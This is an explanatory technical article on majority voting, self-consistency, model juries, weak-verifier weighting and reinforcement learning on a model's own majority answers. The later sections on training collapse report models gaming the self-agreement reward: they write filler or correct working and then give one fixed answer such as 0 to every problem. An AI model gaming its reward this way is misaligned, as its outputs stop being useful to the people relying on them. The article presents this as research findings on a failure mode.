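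The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that, in the two-answer case, any method of identifying the modal answer with a given reliability needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

In practice, accuracy levels off much sooner because many questions have a wide gap. Minerva reached 97% of its final voted accuracy with 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K.

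### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Wang and colleagues found that the winning answer's share of the votes rose with accuracy on GSM8K, and they suggested using low agreement as a warning. Later audits support using this share to rank answers by confidence, but not reading it as the probability that an answer is right.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course drew from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, at 50 samples per question. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority was positive in every condition, from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The largest model was the most consistent but no more accurate than the next size down. Its samples agreed at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA entries, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1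 mini, prompted to write out its reasoning, was wrong on 28% of its entries at the same level of agreement.

Althoubi's results with Qwen3 are more favourable than Ding's. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, when one right and one wrong answer were chosen at random, the right one had more agreement in 92% to 96% of pairs. On four other benchmarks the figure was 81% to 89%. Part of the difference from Ding's findings probably comes from multiple choice, where a lucky guess can't be distinguished from an answer the model knew. Althoubi estimates that 53% of one small model's correct GPQA answers were lucky guesses, assuming that a model guesses evenly among the options when it does not know the answer.

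A developer who wants a system to abstain when agreement is low should therefore set the agreement threshold using the same model and labelled questions of the same type. An 80% threshold would have meant 52% accuracy for one of Ding's models and 72% for another. Even a well-chosen threshold has limited uses. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports a failed attempt to use agreement among a few samples to predict which hard science problems would benefit from a larger vote.

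### Stopping early

Many questions do not need the full number of samples. The safest rule is to stop when the remaining votes can no longer change the result. Nitarach's system for a 2026 competition of 50 olympiad-level problems started eight attempts and cancelled the rest when four agreed. In a plain vote, the other four could at most force a tie. The system ignored early agreement on 0 or 1, presumably because models often fall back on them.

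Statistical rules save more samples by stopping when the leading answer is very likely, rather than certain, to stay ahead. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that a 2023 method called Adaptive-Consistency used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

Such rules can give badly wrong results if they check the evidence after every sample with a formula designed for a single check. When the first two answers agree, the estimated variance is zero, so the result looks certain under a naive rule after only two samples. In about a third of runs simulated by Liu and colleagues, a rule with this fault certified a large lead that did not exist. With an added term that keeps the margin of error above zero, this never happened in 200,000 runs. *CITE* (2026) also gives a stopping rule whose error guarantee holds under repeated checking, including when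 votes carry different weights.

Liu and colleagues' rule can stop sampling, continue or refuse to answer. The version with proven error bounds could not work with the 16 samples per question they had for their language-model tests, so they used an approximate version. On GSM8K, it drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight and refused to answer 18.8% of the questions. Where the guarantee applies, it covers only whether the rule has found the modal answer, not whether that answer is correct.

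### Giving some votes more weight

A plain vote counts a hesitant solution as much as a confident one. A weighted vote gives each response a confidence score *cᵢ* and returns the answer with the largest total

Σᵢ *cᵢ* 1(*aᵢ* = *a*).

The score usually comes from the probabilities the model assigned to tokens as it wrote. Wang and colleagues tried this with PaLM and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. The results were close because the scores, once adjusted for length, were nearly equal.

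Weighting votes still makes little difference with reasoning models. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, weighted 512 solutions per problem by average confidence. In 14 comparisons across three models, accuracy never changed by more than 0.4 points. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. Weighting changed the answer in only 1.5% of cases.

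Discarding responses has a larger effect, which can be helpful or harmful. Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of solutions whose final stretch had the highest confidence, then took a weighted vote. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-8B, a small reasoning model, from 69.6% to 83.9%. It lowered the accuracy of the larger GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%, which Fu and colleagues attribute to overconfidence on problems the model gets wrong. Better confidence scores may help. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* compares two models with nearly the same accuracy on single samples and finds that weighting helped more for the one whose training had rewarded useful confidence scores.

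Plain voting is a sensible default. A developer with labelled problems and hundreds of samples for each can test whether filtering helps a particular model.

### What voting still adds, and its price

Voting still helps reasoning models when they have room to improve. The table shows Fu and colleagues' results on two 2025 contests of 30 problems each, along with the number of tokens a plain majority vote over 512 answers used in total on each contest.

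| Model and contest | Single solution | Vote of 512 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9% | 82.3% | 401 million |
| DeepSeek-8B, Harvard-MIT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 449 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 323 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Harvard-MIT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 409 million |

The 14-point gain in the bottom row amounts to about four more problems solved, at roughly 100 million tokens for each. Fu and colleagues cut token use by 76% and scored 92.0%. They abandoned solutions when the model's confidence dropped and ended the vote once one answer had 95% of the weight.

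Small votes take far less compute. In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for models with and without reasoning. For the reasoning models, that was a gain of only 1.1 points, because they already scored around 95%. Loo reports a similarly small gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same benchmark, from 98% to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost. Loo's method had a second model pick the most consistent answer rather than counting votes.

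More votes can even lower accuracy when time is fixed. In Nitarach's competition, which allowed five hours on one processor, the small model GPT-OSS-20B solved an average of 28.3 out of 50 problems with three votes and 31.0 with eight. With 32 votes, each attempt had less time, and the model solved 26. This score comes from one run, and repeated runs with the same settings differed by up to seven problems, so it indicates only the direction of the effect. The larger GPT-OSS-120B averaged 39.3 with eight votes, and none of Nitarach's changes to its prompts or temperature reliably improved on this.

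*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* also supports using the stronger model rather than a more elaborate vote. Its experiments started with 16 votes from a weak model and let eight responses from a stronger model overrule them. A vote among the stronger model's eight responses alone was more accurate at every threshold, and it didn't require the weak model's 16 votes.

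## When the most common answer is wrong

Voting fails on any question where the model's most common answer is wrong, and drawing more samples makes the failure more certain. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 40% of the time, a majority vote over 41 samples is right only about 10% of the time.

The same thing happens on questions with many possible answers when one mistake is more common than the right answer. Suppose a model often misreads the kennel problem as describing one dog of each breed. It answers 56 in 40% of samples and 147 in 30%, and the answers in the remaining 30% are all different from one another.

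| Samples | Yes-or-no question: vote is right | Kennel: vote returns 147 | Kennel: 147 appears at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 31.5% | 65.7% |
| 41 | 10% | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 2% | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 361 | under 0.1% | 1% | over 99.9% |

The kennel figures assume that the program breaks ties at random, and the voting figures for 41 or more samples are approximate. On the kennel problem, a vote of three does slightly better than a single sample because the scattered answers rarely get two votes, which helps both 147 and 56. A developer who tried only a vote of three could conclude that voting helps on this question, although a vote of several hundred would almost always return 56.

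### Chance error and modal error

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a vote's error into a part that comes from drawing too few samples and a part that comes from the model's most likely answer being wrong. They study models that train on their own majority answers, but the mathematics applies to any vote between two possible answers.

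For a question *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that one sample is right. Let *m* be the number of samples, which is odd so that the vote cannot tie. *B*(*x*) is 1 if the modal answer is wrong, which with two answers means that *p*(*x*) is below 1/2, and 0 if it is right. *V*(*x*) is the probability that a vote of *m* samples misses the modal answer, and *U*(*x*) is the probability that the vote is wrong. Then

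*U*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) + (1 − 2*B*(*x*)) *V*(*x*).

When the modal answer is right, *U* equals *V*, so the vote is wrong only if chance leads it away from the modal answer. When the modal answer is wrong, *U* equals 1 − *V*, and the vote is right only if chance leads it away. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how often that happens:

*V*(*x*) ≤ exp(−2*m*(*p*(*x*) − 1/2)²).

For a whole set of questions, let γ be the smallest distance between *p*(*x*) and 1/2 on any of them, and let α be the share of questions whose modal answer is wrong. The vote's average error rate then differs from α by at most

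exp(−2*m*γ²).

With γ = 0.1, this limit is 44% for 41 samples, 13% for 101 and 1% for about 230. The actual chance error shrinks faster. If the model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 41 samples fails to select that answer only about 10% of the time. But α does not depend on *m*, so taking more samples does not reduce it. Nobody can measure α from the samples alone either, because they show only which answer the model gives most often.

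The formula also explains how accuracy can rise and then fall as more answers are included in the vote. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. A single answer is right 67.5% of the time on average. A vote of five is right 69.9% of the time, because it gains more on the easy half than it loses on the hard half. With 101 answers, accuracy on the easy half is almost 100% and can't rise much further, but accuracy on the hard half has dropped so far that the average is about 58%. The average approaches 50% as more answers are added.

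### Why coverage rises while voting stalls

*Large Language Monkeys* reports that coverage kept rising over thousands of samples while voting barely improved. The researchers drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, or about 20 more problems. They tried three ways of choosing one answer: a plain vote, the top choice of a reward model (a model trained to score responses), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem.

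If a single sample has probability π of being right, the chance that at least one of *n* samples is right is

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ,

which approaches 1 however small π is. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand will appear about ten times in 10,000 samples. That is enough for coverage, but it makes no difference to the vote if a mistake appears 4,000 times.

If such rare right answers were lucky guesses, the working would not help a verifier find them, so the researchers read 105 of the model's solutions to GSM8K problems that ended in the reference answer. The reasoning was valid in 96 of them. On problems that the model solved no more than 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were valid, and three of the other four came from a problem whose reference answer was wrong. The working can therefore help a verifier identify a right answer even when the most common answer is wrong.

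Bay and Yearick prove that the accuracy of majority voting converges to the share of problems whose most common answer is right, which they call the modal ceiling. They then measure the gap between coverage and this ceiling on published samples from two models.

| Model and benchmark | Samples per problem | Coverage | Vote levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
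| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 88% | 45% |

Voting still helped the smaller model a good deal, since a single answer from it was right only about 27% of the time. Voting accuracy stopped improving at about 64 samples. The right answer appeared in more than half the samples on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where the right answer was the most common but not a majority. An analysis that assumed only two possible answers per problem would have put the ceiling on voting accuracy at 20% instead of 45%.

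Bay and Yearick suggest sampling only until the leading answer is stable. They estimate that this takes roughly as many samples as the effective number of answers, 1/Σ *p*(*a*)², where *p*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a*. That can be far too few. In the kennel example, the effective number is about four because two answers account for most of the probability, but separating 40% from 30% takes hundreds of samples. The gap between the two leading answers is a better guide to how many samples are needed.

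They also describe a limit on how precisely repeated attempts can measure a model's accuracy, which is a separate issue from choosing an answer. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are easier than others. If the correlation between them is ρ, the formula for the effective number of votes implies that any number of attempts at one problem counts as at most 1/ρ independent observations. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, ρ was 0.47, so even 10,000 attempts at a problem count as about two. With 128 problems and an average accuracy of 77%, going from one attempt per problem to 10,000 reduces the standard error only from about 3.7 points to 2.6, so reducing it much further requires testing more problems.

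That correlation comes from pooling problems of different difficulty. When Bay and Yearick compared five sampling sessions with the small Llama model, they found a correlation of only 0.0007 within problems. The modal ceiling exists anyway, because a model can make the same mistake in 40% of its samples even when the samples are independent.

### When no sample is right

A better way of choosing among the samples can't help if none of them is right. Ma and Zhang measured how often this happens in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* Across their three open reasoning models and 150 contest questions, voting among 16 responses scored 78.4%, while coverage (how often at least one response was right) was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a right answer was present in only 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so even a perfect verifier would have failed in the other 57%.

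Bay and Yearick's conclusion that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer holds for an older model with thousands of samples per problem. With 16 samples from stronger models, failing to produce the right answer accounts for at least as many errors as failing to recognise it.

Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers per question and replaced the majority answer if enough of the new ones agreed on a different answer. These answers came from the same model reasoning again, from programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, or from a helper model. The table shows how many errors this corrected and introduced per 100 cases.

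| Source of the eight answers | Agreement required | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 5 of 8 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
| Programs | 6 of 8 | 2.59 | 0 |
| Programs | 8 of 8 | 1.70 | 0 |
| More accurate helper | 5 of 8 | 9.04 | about 0.45 |
| More accurate helper | 8 of 8 | 0.52 | about 0.22 |

The two approximate figures follow from the reported gains in accuracy. When five or six votes were enough to overrule the original model, helpers that were less accurate than it introduced more errors than they corrected. Their net effect ranged from a loss of 1.19 points to a gain of 0.52, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

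Asking the same model again rarely corrected a wrong vote. Five matching new answers could replace the original, but when the original was wrong, the new answers were too divided to do so in 60% of cases and gave the same wrong answer again in 31%.

Programs probably did better because running them carries out calculations that the model might get wrong on its own. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, whereas asking the model to predict their output changed no votes. That gain came from only five distinct questions, so its size is very uncertain. Programs offer little protection when the model misreads the question, because a program can run perfectly and still solve the wrong problem.

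The larger gains from using a helper mostly reflect how much better the helper was. With Qwen3-30B as its helper, the weakest model gained 14 points but still scored slightly below the 84.2% that Qwen3-30B scored alone. The most promising pair, gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B as its helper, scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone, but the confidence interval ran from −0.7 to +4.4.

### Juries of different models

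If one model keeps making the same mistake, one remedy is to poll several models that might make different ones. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved every problem once without seeing the others' work, and the panel's answer was the most common one. Liu compared this jury with an ordinary vote by using both methods to choose among the same 12 solutions from Qwen3-235B.

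| Benchmark | Vote of one model | Jury | Right answer among the 12 | Whole panel gives the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 4.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |
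| GSM8K | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 1.4% |

The jury won on every benchmark. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so the 20-point gain amounts to six questions. OlympiadBench has 674 problems, so the gain there is better evidence. Some of the baselines are suspiciously low. Majority voting over Qwen3-235B's answers scored 33.3% on AIME 2025, while Fu and colleagues measured 76.9% for single solutions from a much smaller reasoning model. A jury would improve less on a model that was performing as well as it could.

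Liu attributes the gain to differences in the models' errors. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models of different families. These correlations were measured across many questions, so they partly reflect that some questions are harder for every model. Under the formula for effective votes, four samples with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 1.3 votes, and four models with a correlation of 0.47 are equivalent to 1.7. The improvement is small for three extra models, although the formula is based only on whether two models are both wrong, not on whether they give the same wrong answer.

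Liu treats matching wrong answers separately. The probability that all *M* models make the same mistake is

*s*ᴹ × E[(1 − *p*)ᴹ],

where *p* is the chance that a model gets a given question right, E averages over questions, and *s* is the chance that a model that errs makes the shared mistake. If all four models err on 30% of questions and *s* is 0.6, they agree on a wrong answer on about 4% of questions. A system that uses agreement as its measure of confidence would accept every one of these.

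Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. In the GPQA cases that Liu examined, the models shared a convention, such as giving a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. Liu concludes that shared errors are close to zero in mathematics and noticeable in science. Liu's table doesn't quite support this, since the shared-error rate was higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA.

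In a larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often choose the same wrong answer. It used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and up to ten options, such pairs agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong.

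Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so any claim about growing similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the measure

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

Here *c*ₒ is the average probability that two models choose the same option, and *c*ₑ is the probability expected from two independent models with the same accuracies whose errors spread evenly over the wrong options. A κ of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. They found that κ rises with capability, so the best models, which a developer would most want on a jury, tend to share the most mistakes.

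In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. But a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Liu compared the jury with repeated samples of one panel member, while the Colombian study compared it with the best model available. A jury can beat repeated samples of one member and still lose to the best model, and Liu acknowledges that a jury does not beat its strongest member when the members are very unequal. The type of question matters too, since errors coincide more often on multiple-choice questions than on problems with open numerical answers, where the jury gained most.

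A developer with enough labelled questions to identify the best model should therefore start with that model. Without labels, a vote among models of similar strength is a reasonable choice for problems with open numerical answers. A unanimous vote deserves less trust on multiple-choice questions.

### Weighting several weak verifiers

Unlike a vote, a verifier that reads the solutions can choose an answer that only a few samples reached. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combine many such verifiers in a system called Weaver. They drew 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and scored them with 33 open reward models and judge models.

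Weaver first converts each score into a verdict of right or wrong and discards the least useful verifiers. It then estimates how reliable the others are from how often they agree. Let *q* be the share of responses that are right, *aᵢ* the probability that verifier *i* accepts a right response, and *bᵢ* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If two verifiers err independently, both accept a response with probability

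*aᵢaⱼq* + *bᵢbⱼ*(1 − *q*).

The system can count how often each pair accepts the same response, and it estimates *q* from a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions. With many pairs, it can find the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the counts. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each response is right, and returns the one with the highest probability.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
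|---|---|---|
| Single response | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote of 100 | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage with 100 responses | 81.0% | 91.9% |

On average, Weaver closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between the vote and coverage. The unweighted average did worse than the vote, so the weights matter. Running dozens of large verifiers on every response takes a lot of compute, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance.

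The method's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make independent errors. Suppose 30% of responses are right, and three verifiers each accept 80% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, a response that all three accept has an 89% probability of being right. If the verifiers are effectively copies of one another, the probability is only 53%, but a formula that assumes independence still gives 89%. Verifiers that share a misconception also agree often, so the method can overestimate their reliability. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added verifier helped less than the last, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

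They also tried fitting separate weights for questions of different difficulty, measured by the ratio of right to wrong responses. This measure requires knowing which responses are right, so a system could not use it on new questions.

A developer can learn the weights directly from questions with known outcomes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used 160 such questions to train two methods of combining 15 models' probability forecasts. On 94 questions whose outcomes came after all the models' training data ended, both methods had a lower average squared error than any single model or simple average. One of them, a plain logistic regression that amounts to a weighted sum of the forecasts, did about as well as a neural network.

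## Training a model to agree with its own majority

A developer who has questions but no answers can train a model on them by using the model's majority answer to each question as the reference answer. Researchers call this a pseudo-label. The rest of the procedure is ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This rewards mistakes when the majority is wrong, but models trained this way often improve a great deal before their accuracy collapses.

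### One training step

The program takes a batch of problems, samples several responses to each from the current model, and finds the most common final answer, *y*. A response with final answer *aᵢ* receives the reward

*R*(*aᵢ*, *y*) = 1 if *aᵢ* = *y*, and 0 otherwise.

The update then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. The next step samples from the updated model, so the pseudo-labels can change during training, whereas a reference answer or a written rubric stays the same.

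Here is a batch of two problems with five responses each. The kennel responses come from the altered example, in which three solutions share a mistake. The advantages are the adjusted rewards that Group Relative Policy Optimization calculates.

| Problem and final answer | Responses | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennel, 147 (right) | 2 | 0 | −1.22 | +1.22 |
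| Kennel, 56 (wrong) | 3 | 1 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| Dice, 1/3 (right) | 3 | 1 | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| Dice, other answers (wrong) | 2 | 0 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

Voting has the same effect as a reference answer on the dice problem, but it reverses every sign on the kennel problem. The algorithm adds the contributions of both problems and updates the model once.

Weak majorities get the strongest push per response. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that if a share *f* of the responses match the pseudo-label, each of them has an advantage of

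√((1 − *f*)/*f*).

At *f* = 0.6 this gives the 0.82 in the table. An answer that wins with only a tenth of the votes, which is much more likely to be wrong, gets 3.0.

### Early gains

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. For each question, they sampled 64 responses for the vote and used 32 of them to update the model. The table shows the accuracy of single answers before and after training.

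| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| AMC (an easier high-school contest) | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The 27-point gain on AIME equals about eight of its 30 problems. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did nearly as well as when it trained on the same questions with reference answers. The model's slight loss on GPQA is not surprising, because wrong answers often coincide when there are only four options, and a model that starts close to the 25% expected from guessing has few correct majorities to learn from.

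Zuo and colleagues attribute the success on AIME to "lucky hits". At the start of training, the majority vote was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were the same as they would have been with a reference answer. Even when the pseudo-label is wrong, a wrong response correctly gets a reward of zero as long as it differs from the pseudo-label. Most wrong responses do differ from it because the wrong answers are widely scattered.

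The 92% accuracy overstates how useful the rewards were. The model solved about 13% of these problems, so giving every response a reward of zero would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. The model learns from the rewards of one, and many of those went to wrong answers.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) independently developed nearly the same method, which they called self-rewarded training, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three problem sets and tested it on other contests. Training with votes on 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems matched the best accuracy reached with reference answers, about twice that of the original model. When the model was trained with votes on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy at first rose just as fast as with reference answers. It peaked after about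 400 to 600 steps, at three-quarters of the accuracy eventually reached with reference answers, and then fell steeply.

### What collapse looks like

With 16 problems per step, Shafayat and colleagues' model reached its peak accuracy after seeing 6,400 to 9,600 DAPO problems. It had not yet been through the whole set once, so repeating problems did not cause the decline that followed. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped towards its maximum. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This maximizes the reward because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

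The text before the answer can also remain sensible after a model collapses. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-3B, on science problems with majority rewards. It improved for a time, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, given a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward of 1.0 because every other response to those problems also ended in 0.

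Voting cannot reverse this kind of collapse, because once all responses to a problem agree, they earn the same reward and the problem no longer contributes to the update.

### Sharpening what was already likely

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that training on a model's own majority only makes its most likely answers likelier. They call this sharpening. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer to one problem, and let β set the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training continued on a fixed pseudo-label until it gained nothing more, the new probability would be

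*p*′ = *p* e^(1/β) / (*p* e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

In one version of the kennel problem, the model answers 56 in 40% of samples and 147 in 30%. With β = 1, three rounds of this formula raise the probability of 56 to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, while the probability of 147 falls to 18%, then 8%, then 3%. Each step of real training moves the model only part of the way to the formula's result. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer still approaches 1, assuming the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. Training would then remove the chance error of a vote but leave the modal error unchanged.

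One experiment tested the idea by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems one at a time. The model's most probable answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. The reward was the model's confidence in its own text rather than a vote, so the result supports the argument about votes only indirectly.

When trained on DAPO with majority rewards, the same model at first performed as well as or better than when trained with reference answers, but it later collapsed. He et al. varied the temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for changing the model. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps. They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the settings affect only when it happens.

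Their own results do not support such a general conclusion. When they trained on 32 or 128 problems instead of the full set, accuracy held up for all 600 steps, whereas every set of 512 or more led to reward hacking. In another run, they trained on 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model learned those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC problems still improved. Sharpening cannot explain this improvement if it acts on each problem separately.

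### Wrong labels that cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains such results by the combined effect of all the problems in a batch. Each problem contributes a gradient, the direction in which a small change in the parameters would most increase the reward on that problem, and the update follows the sum of these gradients. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on its own problem, but the effects of many wrong labels can add up and do harm.

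Suppose 30 labels in a batch of 100 are wrong, and each adds an error of length 1 to the update. The sum of these errors has a length of about √30, or 5.5, if they point in unrelated directions, but 30 if they all point the same way.

For errors and gradients of similar size, Wilson and colleagues' result comes to

*E*² = ε × (1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (*B* − 1)ρ).

Here *E* is the length of the sideways error relative to the correct update, *B* is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of problems with wrong labels. ρ is the average cosine between the gradients of different problems when the rewards come from reference answers, and ρₑ is the same average for the errors. A cosine of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are the same. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong and ρ is 0.022, a value measured on one model. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), *E* is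 0.21 for a batch of 256 and 0.07 for a batch ten times larger. If the errors are as aligned as the gradients (ρₑ = ρ), *E* falls only from 0.35 to 0.31, and it stays above 0.30 however large the batch is.

To see which case applies, they calculated updates on the same responses for five models from two families, once with votes and once with reference answers. After they corrected for noise from the choice of problems, the cosine between the two updates was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. They then corrupted the rewards from reference answers. Flipping 20% at random did not change the update's direction, but flipping the same share by a rule that penalised long correct responses and rewarded short wrong ones reduced the cosine to 0.29.

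The comparison leaves out problems on which the responses were all right or all wrong, which made up 92 of the 256 in the main model's first batch. On those problems, a reference answer has no effect on the update, but a vote often does. When every response is wrong, the vote can only reward a mistake. So the close agreement applies to problems the model solves some of the time.

Training on one set of problems also corrected some wrong majority answers on others. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training with votes on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling the untrained model would produce.

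Even so, most of the gain in this run was sharpening. On MATH-500, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points, but the accuracy of a 64-answer majority vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training with reference answers raised the vote's accuracy to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues cannot explain why two methods that agree so closely at each step produce such different final results, and doubling the batch size did not close the gap.

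The sharpening and error-cancellation accounts can both be partly right. The proof by He and colleagues follows one problem whose majority never changes, and in their experiment with 25 problems there were no others in the batch to outweigh a wrong label. In a mixed batch the majority can change, so sharpening does not fully describe training. But the cancellation of errors explains only early training, since Wilson and colleagues stopped measuring at step 20, hundreds of steps before the collapses on DAPO.

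### Why more problems can cause collapse

In Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, collapse begins when a shared tendency, such as a slight bias towards one answer, grows faster than the model settles on separate answers. The paper's mathematical model has *N* yes-or-no problems. The model's leaning towards "yes" on problem *i* is

*zᵢ* = *uᵢ* + λ*v*,

where *uᵢ* affects only that problem, *v* affects them all, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. The probability of "yes" is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). With a vote of three, the average push on a problem is

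*F*(*z*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

which favours whichever answer is already more likely.

Each problem makes up only 1/*N* of the training, so in a larger set *uᵢ* changes more slowly. The shared part, *v*, receives the pushes from every problem. If half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", these pushes cancel, but sampling creates small imbalances. An imbalance grows as long as the problems are undecided, with *p* between about 21% and 79%, and shrinks once they are settled. More problems take longer to settle, which gives the imbalance more time to grow. The critical number of problems is approximately

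*N*꜀ ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)]),

where δ is the size of the imbalance that sampling creates, *a* is the initial leaning, and *F*\* is the largest possible push, about 0.096.

In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 62% for the preferred answer, the critical number of problems was about 536. With fewer problems, accuracy stayed near its starting value of 80%. With more, every problem ended up with the same answer, so the reward approached 1 while accuracy fell to 50%.

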